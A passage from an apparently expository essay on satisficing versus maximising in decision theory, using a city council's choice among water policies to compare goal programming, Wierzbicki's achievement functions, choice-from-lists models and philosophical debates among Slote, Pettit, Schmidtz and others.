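Ogryczak and Lahoda give surpluses a negative weight when minimising, so that a surplus counts as a gain. Their procedure first minimises the worst weighted deviation, then breaks ties by minimising the sum of all the deviations, surpluses included. In the example with two costs, the first step leaves several solutions tied, all with a first cost of 1, and the second step picks the one with a second cost of 2. They prove that the result is never dominated, whatever the targets. They acknowledge that a negative weight breaks with the philosophy of goal programming, which assumes that no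 weight is negative.

Besides objecting to dominated solutions, Lewandowski and Wierzbicki argue that goal programming, which is supposed to put satisficing into practice, fits neither of two reasons for satisficing. If people satisfice because the problem is too complex to optimise, goal programming contradicts that reason, since it solves an optimisation problem by computer and could just as well support maximising. If people could maximise but choose not to, they should know what they are giving up, and goal programming does not show them. The first objection is weaker, because a computer can minimise the distance to a set of targets without anyone having worked out a complete ranking of the options, which may be the hard part. The second applies directly to the council, which would not know that a larger subsidy was available.

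### Wierzbicki's achievement function

Andrzej Wierzbicki, a Polish systems researcher, wanted a function that would use aspiration levels without ever selecting a dominated option. In *A Mathematical Basis for Satisficing Decision Making*, Wierzbicki (1980) starts from an idealised organisation with a boss and a staff. The boss states an aspiration level for each objective, and the staff prepares plans, never offering a dominated one. If the levels are out of reach, the staff gets as close to them as it can. If they are just attainable, it must offer a plan that matches them exactly. If they can be exceeded, it decides how to use the surplus.

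He calls a function that represents such a staff an achievement scalarizing function. ("Scalarizing" means turning several scores into one number.) One of the simplest, in the form that Ogryczak and Lahoda give but turned round so that higher scores are better, is

*A* = min(*w₁*(*x₁* − *a₁*), …, *wₙ*(*xₙ* − *aₙ*)) + *ε* · *S*

Here min is the smallest weighted deviation, *S* is the aggregate score without a cap, and *ε* is a small positive number. The first term rates a policy by its weakest point, and the second adds a little credit for everything else. The table shows the results for a very small *ε* and for a much larger one.

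| | Smallest weighted deviation | *S* | *A* with *ε* = 0.01 | *A* with *ε* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tariff | −2.0 | +9.5 | −1.905 | +2.75 |
| Subsidy | +0.2 | +2.0 | +0.220 | +1.20 |
| Larger subsidy | +0.2 | +5.2 | +0.252 | +2.80 |
| Rationing | −6.0 | +7.0 | −5.930 | −2.50 |
| No change | −8.0 | −0.5 | −8.005 | −8.25 |

Wierzbicki imposes two requirements on such functions. One is *order preservation*, which means that better options get higher scores. In its strong form, an option that is better on one value and worse on none must score higher. The weighted sum *S* meets this requirement, but the smallest deviation alone does not, because it is +0.2 for both subsidies.

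The other requirement is that the options scoring at least as high as the aspiration levels themselves (*A* ≥ 0) should ideally be exactly those that reach every aspiration level. Wierzbicki calls this order representation. The smallest deviation meets this requirement because it is negative whenever there is a shortfall. The sum *S* fails badly, since it gives Tariff +9.5 despite two shortfalls.

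No function whose scores change gradually can meet both requirements in full. Under strong order preservation, a policy that exceeds the aspiration level for sustainability and exactly matches the other three must score above zero, because it is better than a policy that matches all four. If its convenience then drops by a small enough amount, a gradually changing function still scores it above zero, although it now misses an aspiration level. Wierzbicki therefore settles for *order approximation*, which allows a few options that narrowly miss a level to have *A* ≥ 0.

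The number *ε* determines how large a shortfall a surplus can offset. Suppose a policy scores 100 for sustainability, 40 points above the aspiration level, and exactly meets the levels for health and affordability. With *ε* = 0.01, the 40-point surplus can offset a shortfall of about 1.6 points on convenience. Under the plain sum, it could offset 160 points, which is more than the whole scale.

The option with the highest *A* is never dominated. If another option dominated it, that option would be at least as good on every value, so its smallest weighted deviation would be at least as large. It would also be strictly better on some value, so its *S* would be larger. Its *A* would then be higher, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning explains why the function picks the larger subsidy over the smaller one. The proof requires only positive weights and a positive *ε*, so it holds wherever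 the council sets its aspiration levels.

Wierzbicki also shows that the boss keeps control, because setting the aspiration levels at the scores of any option that is not dominated will select that option, provided that *ε* is small enough. For example, if the council set its levels at Tariff's scores of 80, 85, 45 and 20, Tariff would score exactly 0 and every other policy in the table would score below 0. A council that dislikes the first answer can therefore revise its aspiration levels and try again.

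### How much compensation to allow

With a small *ε*, the function is nearly as strict as Simon's rule. It rejects Tariff because of a shortfall on the least important value, the kind of verdict that led to the weighted sum. Lewandowski and Wierzbicki recognise that most decision makers would accept some compensation, so they let the average surplus on other values make up for a shortfall, at a rate the decision maker chooses.

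The council can do this by raising *ε* in the formula for *A*. Tariff passes once *ε* reaches about 0.21, and Rationing only once it reaches about 0.86. Between these figures, the council can accept Tariff, which has modest shortfalls on minor values, and still reject Rationing, which has a large shortfall on health. As *ε* grows further, the ranking approaches that of the plain sum. A moderate *ε* can have some of the effect of a cap and a floor without a jump in the score, but it gives up order approximation, since Tariff passes despite clearly missing two aspiration levels.

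A small *ε* also produces odd rankings among options that reach all their levels. Suppose one policy scores 90, 95, 80 and 41, and another scores 66, 76, 56 and 46. The first is far better on the three most important values and five points worse on convenience, yet with *ε* = 0.01 it gets only 0.356, while the second gets 0.66. The first policy's weakest point is its one-point surplus on convenience, which the low weight shrinks to 0.1. Multiplying by importance makes sense for shortfalls, because a failure on an important value then counts for more, but for surpluses it makes the least important value the most likely to determine the result.

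Users of these methods often choose the multipliers to scale the deviations instead. Ogryczak and Lahoda call them scaling factors and say that analysts usually calculate them in advance rather than asking the decision maker for them. In one version, Lewandowski and Wierzbicki divide each deviation by the distance between the aspiration level and an upper bound on the attainable scores. If the council took 100 as the upper bound for every value, health would get the largest multiplier because its aspiration level of 70 is the closest to 100. The odd ranking would remain, because convenience would still be the first policy's weakest point. It arises because the minimum favours balance, so a council that cares little about balance above the aspiration levels should use a larger *ε* or a different function.

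### Whether an achievement function still satisfices

The function still ranks options that have reached every aspiration level. A council that always adopts the policy with the highest *A* has to compare all the policies, and it will drop Subsidy as soon as the larger subsidy becomes available. In Simon's model, by contrast, the search ends with the first satisfactory option. Wierzbicki noted that people often satisfice because they have no time to optimise, so one could object to a model in which the staff always finds undominated plans. He replied that the staff's time could limit which plans count as available, and that the staff does not have to maximise the value of the whole organisation.

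Lewandowski and Wierzbicki later called the approach *quasisatisficing*. A person who cannot reach her aspiration levels tries to get closer to them by maximising. Once she can reach them, she may go on maximising or stop for a good reason, such as keeping an agreement with others. They argue that a person has no rational reason to accept a dominated option if she is certain that she has listed every relevant outcome, but could have one if her list may be incomplete. For example, the council's four values do not include the cost to the city budget. If the larger subsidy costs much more, it dominates Subsidy only because the list omits that cost, and the council may have good reason to prefer Subsidy.

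Whether the council satisfices or maximises depends on how it uses *A*. If it accepts the first policy with *A* ≥ 0, it satisfices, and with a small *ε* its standard is close to Simon's. If it has a computer search for the highest *A*, it maximises a function whose shape depends on its aspiration levels. It can also combine the two by having the computer maximise *A* to find an undominated policy and then deciding whether that policy is good enough. For this, the council needs aspiration levels and scaling factors, but no complete ranking of its own.

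## Comparison with maximising a weighted sum

Comparisons of satisficing with maximising often treat two differences as one: how the decision maker combines the values, and what she does with the combined result. Papi (2013), in *Satisficing and maximizing consumers in a monopolistic screening model*, describes a car buyer who cares about price and emissions. If she is a maximiser, low enough emissions can make up for a higher price, but if she is a satisficer with an aspiration level for each, she rejects any car above her price limit, however low its emissions. In the model, a monopolist does not know which kind of customer it faces, and the satisficer never gets a product better than her aspiration levels unless maximisers are common enough.

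Papi attributes this result to the satisficer's refusal to trade one attribute against another. She refuses because of how she combines her values. A satisficer who used the aggregate score *S* would, like the maximiser, accept a high price for a clean enough car, and would differ from him only in how she used the total.

### Four aspiration levels, one cutoff

Without a cap, the formula for *S* splits into two sums:

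*S* = (*w₁x₁* + … + *wₙxₙ*) − (*w₁a₁* + … + *wₙaₙ*)

The first sum is the option's weighted-sum utility, *U*. The second, *K*, applies the same weights to the aspiration levels and is the same for every option. Then *S* = *U* − *K*, so *S* ≥ 0 exactly when *U* ≥ *K*. An option is good enough if its weighted-sum utility reaches the weighted sum of the aspiration levels.

For the council, *K* is 0.4 × 60 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.1 × 40 = 59.

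| | Weighted-sum utility *U* | *S* = *U* − 59 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tariff | 68.5 | +9.5 | good enough |
| Rationing | 66 | +7 | good enough |
| Subsidy | 61 | +2 | good enough |
| No change | 58.5 | −0.5 | not good enough |

The council set four aspiration levels, but the verdicts depend only on their weighted sum, 59. Levels of 80, 70, 30 and 0 have the same weighted sum, so they would give every policy the same aggregate score. Simon's rule, however, tests each value separately, so the new levels would change the only passing policy from Subsidy to Tariff.

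This can defeat the purpose of changing a level. Suppose a councillor objects to Rationing's health score of 50 and persuades the others to raise the aspiration level for health from 70 to 90. The cutoff rises by 6 points to 65. Rationing still passes with 66, while Subsidy, which scores 72 on health, now fails with 61. The councillor wanted to protect health, but she only raised the total required, which Rationing can still reach by saving water.

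The separate levels still matter when the weights change. With the low-income household's weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2, the original levels give a cutoff of 53, which rules out Tariff (51.5) and Rationing (46). The alternative levels of 80, 70, 30 and 0 give a cutoff of 37, which both policies pass. A city that applies one set of aspiration levels to people with different priorities therefore has to consider each level. The levels also affect where a policy appears weak. At the alternative levels, Subsidy appears to fall 18 points short on sustainability, although its aggregate score is still +2.

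For a fixed set of weights, the individual levels affect the verdicts only if the scoring changes slope, jumps or stops at them. Under straight-line scoring, raising a level lowers every option's score by the same amount. With a cap, the amount depends on how well the option does on that value. If the council capped surpluses at 10 points and then moved to the alternative levels, Subsidy would fail and Rationing would pass, the reverse of the capped verdicts at the original levels. Wierzbicki built this dependence into his achievement functions, which have to depend nonlinearly on the aspiration levels. His staff is supposed to take each level seriously as a target, and a plain weighted sum would let it consider only their total.

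### Taking the best or taking the first that passes

The cutoff doesn't affect a maximiser's choice. Subtracting 59 from every policy's weighted sum leaves the policies in the same order, so he adopts Tariff whatever the aspiration levels are. The satisficer may adopt Tariff, Rationing or Subsidy. If she considers the policies one at a time and adopts the first that passes, she will choose Rationing whenever she comes to it before the other two.

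She gives up some utility in return for a shorter search. If every order is equally likely, each of the three acceptable policies has a one-in-three chance of being the first acceptable one she meets, and the average utility of her choice is about 65.2, 3.3 points below Tariff. She examines 1.25 policies on average, while the maximiser examines all four. Because she never accepts a policy below 59 when one above it is available, her loss cannot exceed 9.5 points, the difference between 59 and Tariff's 68.5.

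The difference between the two decision makers is larger than these averages suggest, because a weighted-sum maximiser would never choose Subsidy, whatever positive weights he used. No single policy dominates Subsidy, but a mixture of the others does. A mixture of 55% No change, 25% Tariff and 20% Rationing scores 62, 72.5, 57.75 and 44, which beats Subsidy on three values and matches it on the fourth. The mixture therefore has a higher weighted sum than Subsidy for any positive weights. That sum is a weighted average of the other three policies' sums, so at least one of those policies must also beat Subsidy.

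The council can't adopt this mixture, which is only a calculation, and it may still want Subsidy because that policy passes under any weights. No set of weights would lead a maximiser to choose Subsidy, but a satisficer can choose it by considering it early.

Raising the cutoff brings the satisficer closer to the maximiser. At 66 only Tariff and Rationing pass, and at 68.5 only Tariff does. Tyson (2005), in *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*, treats maximising as the special case of satisficing in which the threshold equals the highest available utility. But to set the cutoff there deliberately, the council would have to know that 68.5 was the highest available utility, which it could normally learn only by assessing all the policies.

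### Satisficing as maximisation with ties

It is also possible to describe the satisficer as a maximiser of a different function. Suppose that the council accepts every policy with *S* ≥ 0 and, if none passes, accepts the one with the highest *S*. These are exactly the policies with the highest value of

min(*S*, 0)

which is *S* when *S* is negative and 0 otherwise.

The function never exceeds 0, and it equals 0 for exactly the policies that pass. If at least one policy passes, the passing policies therefore tie for the maximum. If none passes, every *S* is negative, so min(*S*, 0) equals *S* and the policy with the smallest overall shortfall has the highest value. For the council, Tariff, Rationing and Subsidy tie at 0 and No change gets −0.5. If the three leading policies turned out to be unlawful, No change would have the highest remaining value and the council would choose it.

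The result also holds if a satisficer who finds nothing satisfactory postpones the decision instead, a possibility Papi notes. We can treat postponing as another option, ranked below every policy that passes and above every policy that fails. The satisficer still always takes a top-ranked option.

Armstrong (2011) makes the same point in passing in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a forum post about artificial agents. He writes that an agent content with a certain level of utility is just a maximiser whose utility function has an upper bound. He distinguishes this agent from one content with a certain level of *expected* utility, which can behave differently when outcomes are uncertain.

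So a satisficer with a fixed standard need not be inconsistent. Someone who knew only which policies the council would accept could describe it as maximising a utility function that stops rising at 59. Both descriptions predict the same acceptable set, so the set is not evidence against either.

The flat function may not express what the council cares about. It gives Tariff and Subsidy the same value, although Tariff is 7.5 points ahead on the council's own scores. If the council would choose Tariff when offered both, then min(*S*, 0) summarises its stopping rule but misstates its preferences. If it is indifferent to anything beyond 59, the flat function is accurate and the council loses nothing by stopping early. Philosophers who object to satisficing usually have the first case in mind, because there the council knowingly passes over a policy it considers better.

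The representation also leaves open which of the tied policies the council will adopt, what happens when its standard changes, and how much work the decision takes. Simon introduced satisficing to address these matters.

### Reducing several targets to the smallest margin

Armstrong's post argued that a satisficing program able to rewrite itself could easily reach its target by turning into a maximiser. Readers debated whether this still follows when the program has several targets. One objected that it does not, because maximising one quantity could destroy the program's chances of getting enough of another.

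Another participant replied that the case of several targets reduces to the case of one. If an agent wants *U₁* to exceed *N₁* and *U₂* to exceed *N₂*, it can try to get min(*U₁* − *N₁*, *U₂* − *N₂*) above zero. This is the smaller of the two margins, so if it is positive, both are. The reduction is exact when outcomes are certain, but when they are uncertain, an option can reach both targets on average even though every possible outcome misses one or the other.

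For the water policies, the smallest margin is +2 for Subsidy and −20 for each of the others, so only Subsidy passes. The reduction reproduces Simon's rule, which lets no surplus make up for a shortfall. The compensatory rule also reduces to a single number, *S*, but gives different verdicts. Any pass-or-fail rule can be reduced to one number by writing 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The reduction therefore doesn't show that the number of values is unimportant, because that single number depends on the values.

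The first reader replied that raising the smallest of many margins is far more constrained than raising a single quantity. The reader argued that the more things the agent has to keep above target, the more likely it is that something left off the list is linked to one of them and so gets some protection. Because people care about hundreds or thousands of things, an agent that covered a good share of them might find it hard to neglect the rest completely. The other participant agreed that combining the quantities was sensible but still saw no benefit in satisficing the combination.

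Algebra can't settle that disagreement, because whether covering more values protects the missing ones depends on how the values are connected in the world. For example, the council's list leaves out the city budget. Adding a fifth or sixth value would protect the budget only if meeting the new target happened to require sound finances.

### How the order decides between tied options

Ordinary choice theory treats the options as an unordered set. Rubinstein and Salant (2006), in *A model of choice from lists*, study rules that pick one option from each ordered list, such as job offers arriving one after another. Their version of Simon's satisficer takes the first satisfactory option, or the last option on the list if none is satisfactory.

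They ask how far such a rule can depend on order and still be consistent. One of their conditions is that removing an option the person did not choose must not change her choice. Another is that dividing the list into two parts, choosing from each, and then choosing between the two winners must give the same result as choosing from the whole list. The two conditions are equivalent.

The satisficing council meets both. Suppose the policies come up in the order Rationing, No change, Tariff, Subsidy. The council adopts Rationing. If one committee considered the first two policies and another the last two, they would send forward Rationing and Tariff, in that order, and the council would again adopt Rationing. Withdrawing Tariff would not change the council's choice either.

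Rubinstein and Salant prove that a rule meets these conditions exactly when it maximises some preference ranking and breaks ties by position. Within each group of tied options, the person must always take the first or always take the last. Simon's satisficer has two such groups. She takes the first satisfactory option or, if none is satisfactory, the last option on the list. The council's satisfactory policies also form a single group, but its fallback ranks the others by *S*. Maximising min(*S*, 0) and taking the first of any policies that tie therefore fully describes the council's behaviour. If the person's choice must also stay the same whatever the order of the list, the only rules left are those that maximise a strict ranking, which has no ties.

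A consistent rule can therefore still give power to whoever draws up the list. An official who prefers Rationing can get it adopted by putting it first on the agenda, without misstating any scores. Salant (2011), in *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality*, opens with a commercial example. American Airlines studied travel agents' bookings in 1981 and found that 53% were for the flight at the top of the list and almost 92% were for one on the opening screen. American owned the leading reservation system, so it had an incentive to list its own flights first. The US government regulated the displays after smaller airlines alleged that American and United were manipulating them. The booking figures show why airlines would compete over the order, but they do not prove that the agents were satisficing, since the flights at the top of the screen may also have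 been the most suitable.

Rubinstein and Salant show that when the order is random, the conditions also imply that adding options never makes an existing option more likely to be chosen. Rationing has a one-in-three chance of being chosen when all three acceptable policies are available. That chance would rise to one in two if the city withdrew Subsidy, and fall to one in four if the city added a fourth acceptable policy to the original three.

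People who can examine only part of a list may break this pattern. Rubinstein and Salant asked 131 students to imagine editing a law journal with seven recommended papers, numbered arbitrarily, and time to read only three. About 39% chose papers 1, 2 and 3, and 19% chose 1, 4 and 7, the first, middle and last. Only 14% included paper 5. In a list of nine, paper 5 would be in the middle, so more people might well pick it despite its having more competitors. This extrapolates from one hypothetical question, but it suggests that people don't look at options in random order and that the order needs its own explanation.

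### When the standard depends on the options

The consistency results assume that the cutoff stays at 59. If the cutoff depends on which policies are on the list, removing a policy that the council was not going to choose can change its decision. Suppose the council requires a policy to reach the average utility of those on the list. It adopts Rationing from the list Rationing, Tariff, Subsidy, where the average is about 65.2. If the city then withdraws Subsidy, the average rises to 67.25, Rationing no longer passes, and the council adopts Tariff.

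Tyson studies standards of this kind, with a threshold that can differ from one menu (set of available options) to another. He works with the whole set of acceptable options and leaves open which one the person takes. Classical choice theory imposes two conditions on such sets. Under *Contraction*, an acceptable option must remain acceptable when other options are removed from the menu. Under *Strong Expansion*, if any of the old options is still acceptable after a menu grows, every option that was acceptable before must still be acceptable.

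The two conditions together are equivalent to the *weak axiom of revealed preference*. Under this axiom, if a person ever accepts one option while another is available, she cannot accept the second and reject the first when both are available. If the council uses a fixed cutoff and falls back on the highest *S*, it satisfies the axiom, as anyone who maximises a single function must. The council accepts No change when it is the only policy available, but rejects it once Subsidy is also available. This does not violate Strong Expansion, because none of the old options remains acceptable.

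Tyson keeps Strong Expansion and gives up Contraction because people may fail to notice some of their own preferences when a choice is complicated. He assumes that anyone who notices a preference in a large menu will also notice it in a smaller one. His main example has four unnamed options, which can be replaced here by the water policies. When all four are available, the council notices only that No change is worse than each of the others, so it accepts the other three. Removing No change makes the choice simpler, and the council then notices that it prefers Tariff to both Rationing and Subsidy, so it accepts only Tariff. Subsidy is therefore acceptable in the larger menu but not in the smaller one. The council's utility threshold is 61 for the larger menu and 68.5 for the smaller one.

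This gives one answer to where aspiration levels come from, since the threshold here depends on how much the person can take in. The assumption behind it can fail when the menu itself provides information. If engineers add emergency rationing to the list, the council may infer that the reservoirs are low and see for the first time that a weak policy is worse than a strong one. It then notices a preference in the larger menu that it would have missed in the smaller one.

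Tyson's conditions also restrict how a standard may change. When a menu grows, the new threshold must either be higher than the utility of every old option or be no higher than the old threshold. The council that uses the average utility as its threshold can break this requirement. When the options are Tariff, Rationing and No change, the average is about 64.3 and the first two pass. If someone then proposes a policy with a utility of 75, the average rises to 67, so Tariff still passes but Rationing does not. Many people would find it natural to raise their standards a little after seeing something better, but Strong Expansion rules out doing it this way. That may be a reason to doubt the condition as an account of how people satisfice, rather than to call the council confused.

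If the threshold may vary with the menu in any way, satisficing has far fewer testable implications. For a finite set of options, Tyson shows that satisficing with some utility function and some threshold for each menu fits a person's choices as long as they contain no cycle of a certain kind. For example, she must not accept Tariff and reject Rationing in one menu and do the opposite in another. The condition also rules out cycles through three or more options. A researcher who explains every surprising choice by a change in aspiration levels therefore makes a weak claim, but evidence could still refute it.

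### The cost of keeping track

The function min(*S*, 0) does not show how much work it takes to find its maximum. Salant measures one part of that work by imagining a simple machine that reads a list of options and has a limited number of internal states. Each state stores the information the machine needs from earlier in the list. The complexity of a rule is the smallest number of states a machine needs to carry it out.

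A maximiser has to remember the best option so far to compare it with later ones, so it needs nearly as many states as there are possible options. Simon's satisficer needs only one state, "nothing satisfactory yet", because it stops at the first satisfactory option and takes the last option if the list runs out.

The council's fallback needs more memory than Simon's. To adopt the policy with the highest *S* when none passes, the council must remember the best policy it has rejected so far. If 60 out of 100 possible policies were unacceptable, it would need about 60 states, compared with about 100 for the maximiser and one for Simon's satisficer. Much of the memory that Simon's satisficer saves therefore comes from accepting any unsatisfactory option when none passes.

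Salant proves that every rule simpler than maximising, in this sense, depends on the order of the list, so a decision maker who wants to save memory has to accept some order effects. He also finds that when the number of states is limited, the rules with the highest expected utility are a form of satisficing with several thresholds, which the decision maker adjusts according to what has already appeared. Someone who follows such a rule tends to choose from the beginning of the list, but moving an option to the very end can also make it more likely to be chosen.

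In this second result, satisficing solves a maximisation problem that penalises the use of memory. Real satisficers need not have solved that problem, which may be harder than the choice it is meant to simplify. Memory is also only one of the demands of choosing, as Salant acknowledges when he sets aside the effort of searching for options and finding out which are feasible. For a city council, memory is probably the smallest of these demands, because a clerk can write down the best policy so far, whereas simulating one more may take months. The council's main reason to stop at the first acceptable policy is the effort of assessing the next one, which a count of states leaves out.

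## Whether it can be rational to pass over a better option

A council that adopts Rationing to save months of simulation may never learn that Tariff scores higher. Hardly anyone denies that stopping a search early in this way can make sense. Philosophers disagree about whether a council can rationally pick the lower-scoring policy because it is good enough when it has already scored both, trusts its scores and could adopt either one tomorrow.

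### Slote's defence of moderation

Michael Slote defended choices of this kind in *Beyond Optimizing* (1989). In *Rationality within Reason* (1992), Schmidtz examines one of Slote's examples, in which a man who has to move receives a good offer for his house. He could wait a few days for a higher offer at no cost or risk, but he accepts at once. He isn't worried that the buyer will back out, and he doesn't mind haggling. He wants no more than a good price. Hurka, in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, retells another of Slote's examples, in which someone who has had a good lunch passes up a free chocolate bar that she would enjoy.

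Slote's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The seller and the person who has had lunch choose sensibly, by ordinary standards.
2. Both know they could do better, and no hidden cost, risk or competing aim explains why they don't.
3. So a person can rationally take less than the best available, even when only her own good is at stake.

Schmidtz doubts that anyone can hold the first two premises together. In real housing markets, a seller who turns down a good offer may not get another. Our intuition that the seller is being reasonable comes from those markets, so we can't assume it would still hold if we stipulated that there was no such risk.

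Slote also argued that a rational person doesn't always need a reason for choosing one thing over another. A woman may take a particular blouse from her wardrobe without being able to say why. Schmidtz agrees that she is not irrational. If she is late for a train, she has good reason to leave the choice to impulse. But that doesn't make it rational to compare two blouses, judge one better and deliberately put on the other.

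Philosophers disagree about how radical Slote's view was. Tucker, in *How to Think About Satisficing*, reads him as holding that a moderate person always has some reason to take the best option, but may weigh that reason against the fact that she doesn't need any more. On that reading, the lesser option has something in its favour besides being good enough. Slote later changed his mind about satisficing.

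### Pettit's reply

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit answered an earlier version of Slote's view in 1984. Schmidtz makes the same reply, which comes to this:

1. Whatever makes one option better than another is a reason to choose it.
2. That an option is good enough is no reason to prefer it to a better one, because the better one is good enough too.
3. A choice is rational only if the person did not recognise clearly better reasons for an option she passed over.
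4. So it is irrational to choose the worse option knowingly, unless something else counts in its favour.

Schmidtz applies this to a seller who has two satisfactory offers at once, the case that Simon's answers did not cover. She can't defend taking the smaller offer by calling it satisfactory, since the larger one is satisfactory too. If the council takes its weights as exact, it is in the same position when choosing between Subsidy and Tariff, even though min(*S*, 0) ranks the two equally.

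Tucker thinks that critics of satisficing assume too readily that someone who has a reason to choose the better option makes a mistake if she doesn't. Some reasons, which he calls *merely justifying*, may make a choice appropriate without making it inappropriate to choose otherwise. A satisficer could then hold that the advantages of a better option require us to take it only if the alternative leaves us badly off. Once the alternative is good enough, those advantages permit us to take the better option but no longer require it.

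This shows that Pettit's argument needs a premise that satisficers can deny, but not that the premise is false. Tucker considers the debate a stalemate, with no good argument yet on either side. The council would have to explain why a reason should lose its force exactly where *S* reaches zero. It could answer that *S* = 0 matches a policy that just satisfies every value, but a critic can still ask why further improvements should become optional at that point.

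### General and restricted rules

Tenenbaum, in *Acting and satisficing*, distinguishes two rules that people defend as "satisficing". Under the *general* rule, every set of options has a level, and a person may choose any option simply because it reaches that level. The *restricted* rule allows this only in some situations, such as when time is short or the options are hard to compare.

If the council reads *S* ≥ 0 as permission to adopt any policy that passes, it follows the general rule, which Tenenbaum finds very implausible. If two ice creams cost the same and are equally fattening, being good enough doesn't justify choosing the worse one. The general rule also treats two different situations alike. A homeowner may reasonably accept $150,000 even if she could probably get more by holding out, but if a buyer wrote down two offers, $150,000 and $160,000, it would be absurd to take the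 lower.

The restricted rule distinguishes the two cases, because holding out means weeks of anxiety and choosing between two written offers does not. But a maximiser can draw the same distinction. The homeowner settles for less money because she also wants peace of mind, so she may be getting as much as she can of what she wants overall. Defenders of satisficing therefore face a dilemma, because the general rule is hard to believe and the restricted rule seems compatible with maximising.

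One might object that the homeowner seems free either to accept now or to hold out, whereas a maximiser should be able to say which is better. Maximisers can reply that her preferences may not settle exactly how much money convenience is worth to her. Her ranking would then have gaps, and several choices would be permissible without any being worse than another.

Tenenbaum's own defence of satisficing concerns aims that are vague and take a long time to achieve. Someone who wants to run a marathon, for example, needn't have decided when, or how fast. He argues that people pursuing such an aim can't maximise and have to satisfice. Saving water is also a vague aim, but the council has already replaced it with a score from 0 to 100, which can be maximised.

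### Satisficing for the sake of something wider

Schmidtz accepts satisficing as a strategy. He distinguishes a *local* optimum, where one part of life goes as well as possible, from a *global* optimum, where life as a whole does. Someone who spent months finding the best toothpaste would reach a local optimum but make their life as a whole go worse. Working out the ideal moment to stop looking could waste time too, because it requires information that isn't worth collecting.

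People therefore impose limits on their own projects. A house hunter might look for a month and take the best house she has seen, or stop at the first one that meets her standard. She can also use both rules and stop at whichever point comes first. The standard limits how good a house she holds out for. With only the time limit, she would search for the whole month even if she found a suitable house on the first day. Some goals also bring benefits only once the search is over. A person who never stops looking for a better spouse misses the benefits of committing to one.

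Schmidtz also separates satisficing from moderation. Moderation concerns how much a person wants, while satisficing concerns how she goes about getting it. Someone who will settle for nothing less than a million dollars by age thirty may still satisfice, with a very high aspiration level. This distinction is a difficulty for Slote's examples, which rely heavily on the seller's modest wants. If the seller wants no more than a good price, a higher offer may not be better for him.

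On Schmidtz's account, the council may stop at Rationing if it needs the time for housing or schools. This justification doesn't depend on exact weights. But it gives the council no reason to choose Subsidy over Tariff once it has scored both, unless Subsidy leaves more time or money for its other work.

### Options that cannot be ranked

Everything so far assumes that one option is better. Schmidtz begins his paper with a case where this is doubtful, in which a person must choose between fighting for a cause he believes in and staying with a family that needs him. Each option may be best by one of his ideals and worst by another. If neither ideal is subordinate to the other, there may be no best trade-off.

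Schmidtz thinks that such conflicts are common and that a good life makes them likely. People get the full value of their ideals, spouses and children only by caring about them for their own sake, and such goals tend to become incommensurable. Happiness isn't a common measure, because happiness in marriage does not replace what a person loses when a career collapses. People could avoid these conflicts by caring about fewer things, but Schmidtz thinks they would lose too much by doing so.

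A person in this position can still reason about what to do by rejecting options that serve none of her goals. If she finds no way to resolve the conflict, she can pick one of the rest, because picking is better than never deciding. Schmidtz illustrates this with an example from the philosopher John Pollock, in which an immortal owns a bottle of wine that improves every day by enough to justify waiting another day. No day is best for drinking it, but choosing a day is better than waiting forever. Unlike the cause and the family, any two days for drinking the wine have a clear order.

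When one policy dominates another, as the larger subsidy dominates Subsidy, it ranks higher whatever positive weights the council uses. Pettit's argument then applies in full, provided the four values cover everything the council cares about. Tariff, by contrast, is 18 points better than Subsidy on sustainability and 13 on health, but 7 points worse on affordability and 22 on convenience, so whether it is better overall depends on the weights.

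Suppose the council is confident only that each weight lies within 0.1 of the stated figure and that the weights add up to 1. The table shows *S* for the stated weights and three other sets within that range.

| Weights (sustainability, health, affordability, convenience) | Tariff | Rationing | Subsidy | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | +9.5 | +7 | +2 | −0.5 |
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 | +8.5 | +13 | +2 | −3 |
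| 0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | +9 | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 | +3.5 | +3 | +2 | +5 |

Tariff, Rationing and Subsidy pass under every set of weights in the range, including those not shown, but their ranking is much less secure. Tariff beats Subsidy by at least 1.5 points throughout the range, while none of the other five possible pairs has a consistent winner. Subsidy could beat Tariff only if the weights were off by more than 0.125.

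Pettit's argument therefore still counts against adopting Subsidy when Tariff is available, but not against adopting Rationing. Schmidtz's condition forbids passing over an option when one recognises *clearly* better reasons for it, and the council can't say that the reasons for Tariff are clearly better than those for Rationing.

*We Are Optimizers*, a manuscript that defends maximising, argues that cases where no option is best do not support satisficing, because a person who picks a good enough option has not given up anything better. Tucker also says such choices are not satisficing in his strict sense, because the person may want as much as possible of each value and accept less of one only to get more of another. In *Satisficing: Not Good Enough*, the philosopher Henry Richardson agrees that optimising is impossible when people need to trade off incommensurable values, but he calls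 the point relatively banal.

*We Are Optimizers* goes further and claims that nobody can call an option good enough without being able to tell which option is best. It argues that calling one option good enough and another not already ranks the first above the second. The water policies are a counterexample. Subsidy passes under every set of weights in the range and No change does not, yet No change beats Subsidy under the weights in the last row. The council can be sure that Subsidy is good enough without being sure that it is better, because it compares each policy with the aspiration levels instead of with the other policies.

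The manuscript also treats options that nobody can rank as equally good choices, but they are not tied in the ordinary sense. If Tariff and Rationing were exactly equal, a slightly improved Rationing would beat Tariff. Yet when Rationing's convenience score rises from 30 to 35, Tariff still wins under the stated weights and loses under those in the second row. The council could therefore switch from the improved Rationing to Tariff, and then from Tariff to the original Rationing. Neither switch is to a clearly worse policy, but the council ends up with a policy dominated by the one it started with. To prevent this, it has to remember what it has already turned down.

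Rough weights can be enough to identify the best option. *We Are Optimizers* borrows an example from Richardson about an engineer choosing between concrete and two kinds of asphalt for a road. With weights of 0.2 for drainage, 0.1 for ease of paving and 0.7 for durability, concrete scores 0.70, hot-rolled asphalt 0.66 and porous asphalt 0.59. The manuscript grants that the engineer can't tell whether 0.7 is more accurate than 0.68. But given how the materials score on each criterion, concrete comes first whenever durability has more than half the total weight. The engineer therefore has a clear best option and no good reason to choose a worse one at the same cost.

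### Absolute and comparative thresholds

Hurka distinguishes two meanings of "good enough". *Absolute-level* satisficing requires an outcome above a fixed level of goodness, while *comparative* satisficing requires one reasonably close to the best available. If every option falls below the fixed level, the absolute version requires as much improvement as possible, and the comparative version requires only a reasonable share of it. If things are already above that level, the absolute version requires nothing more, but the comparative version still requires improvement.

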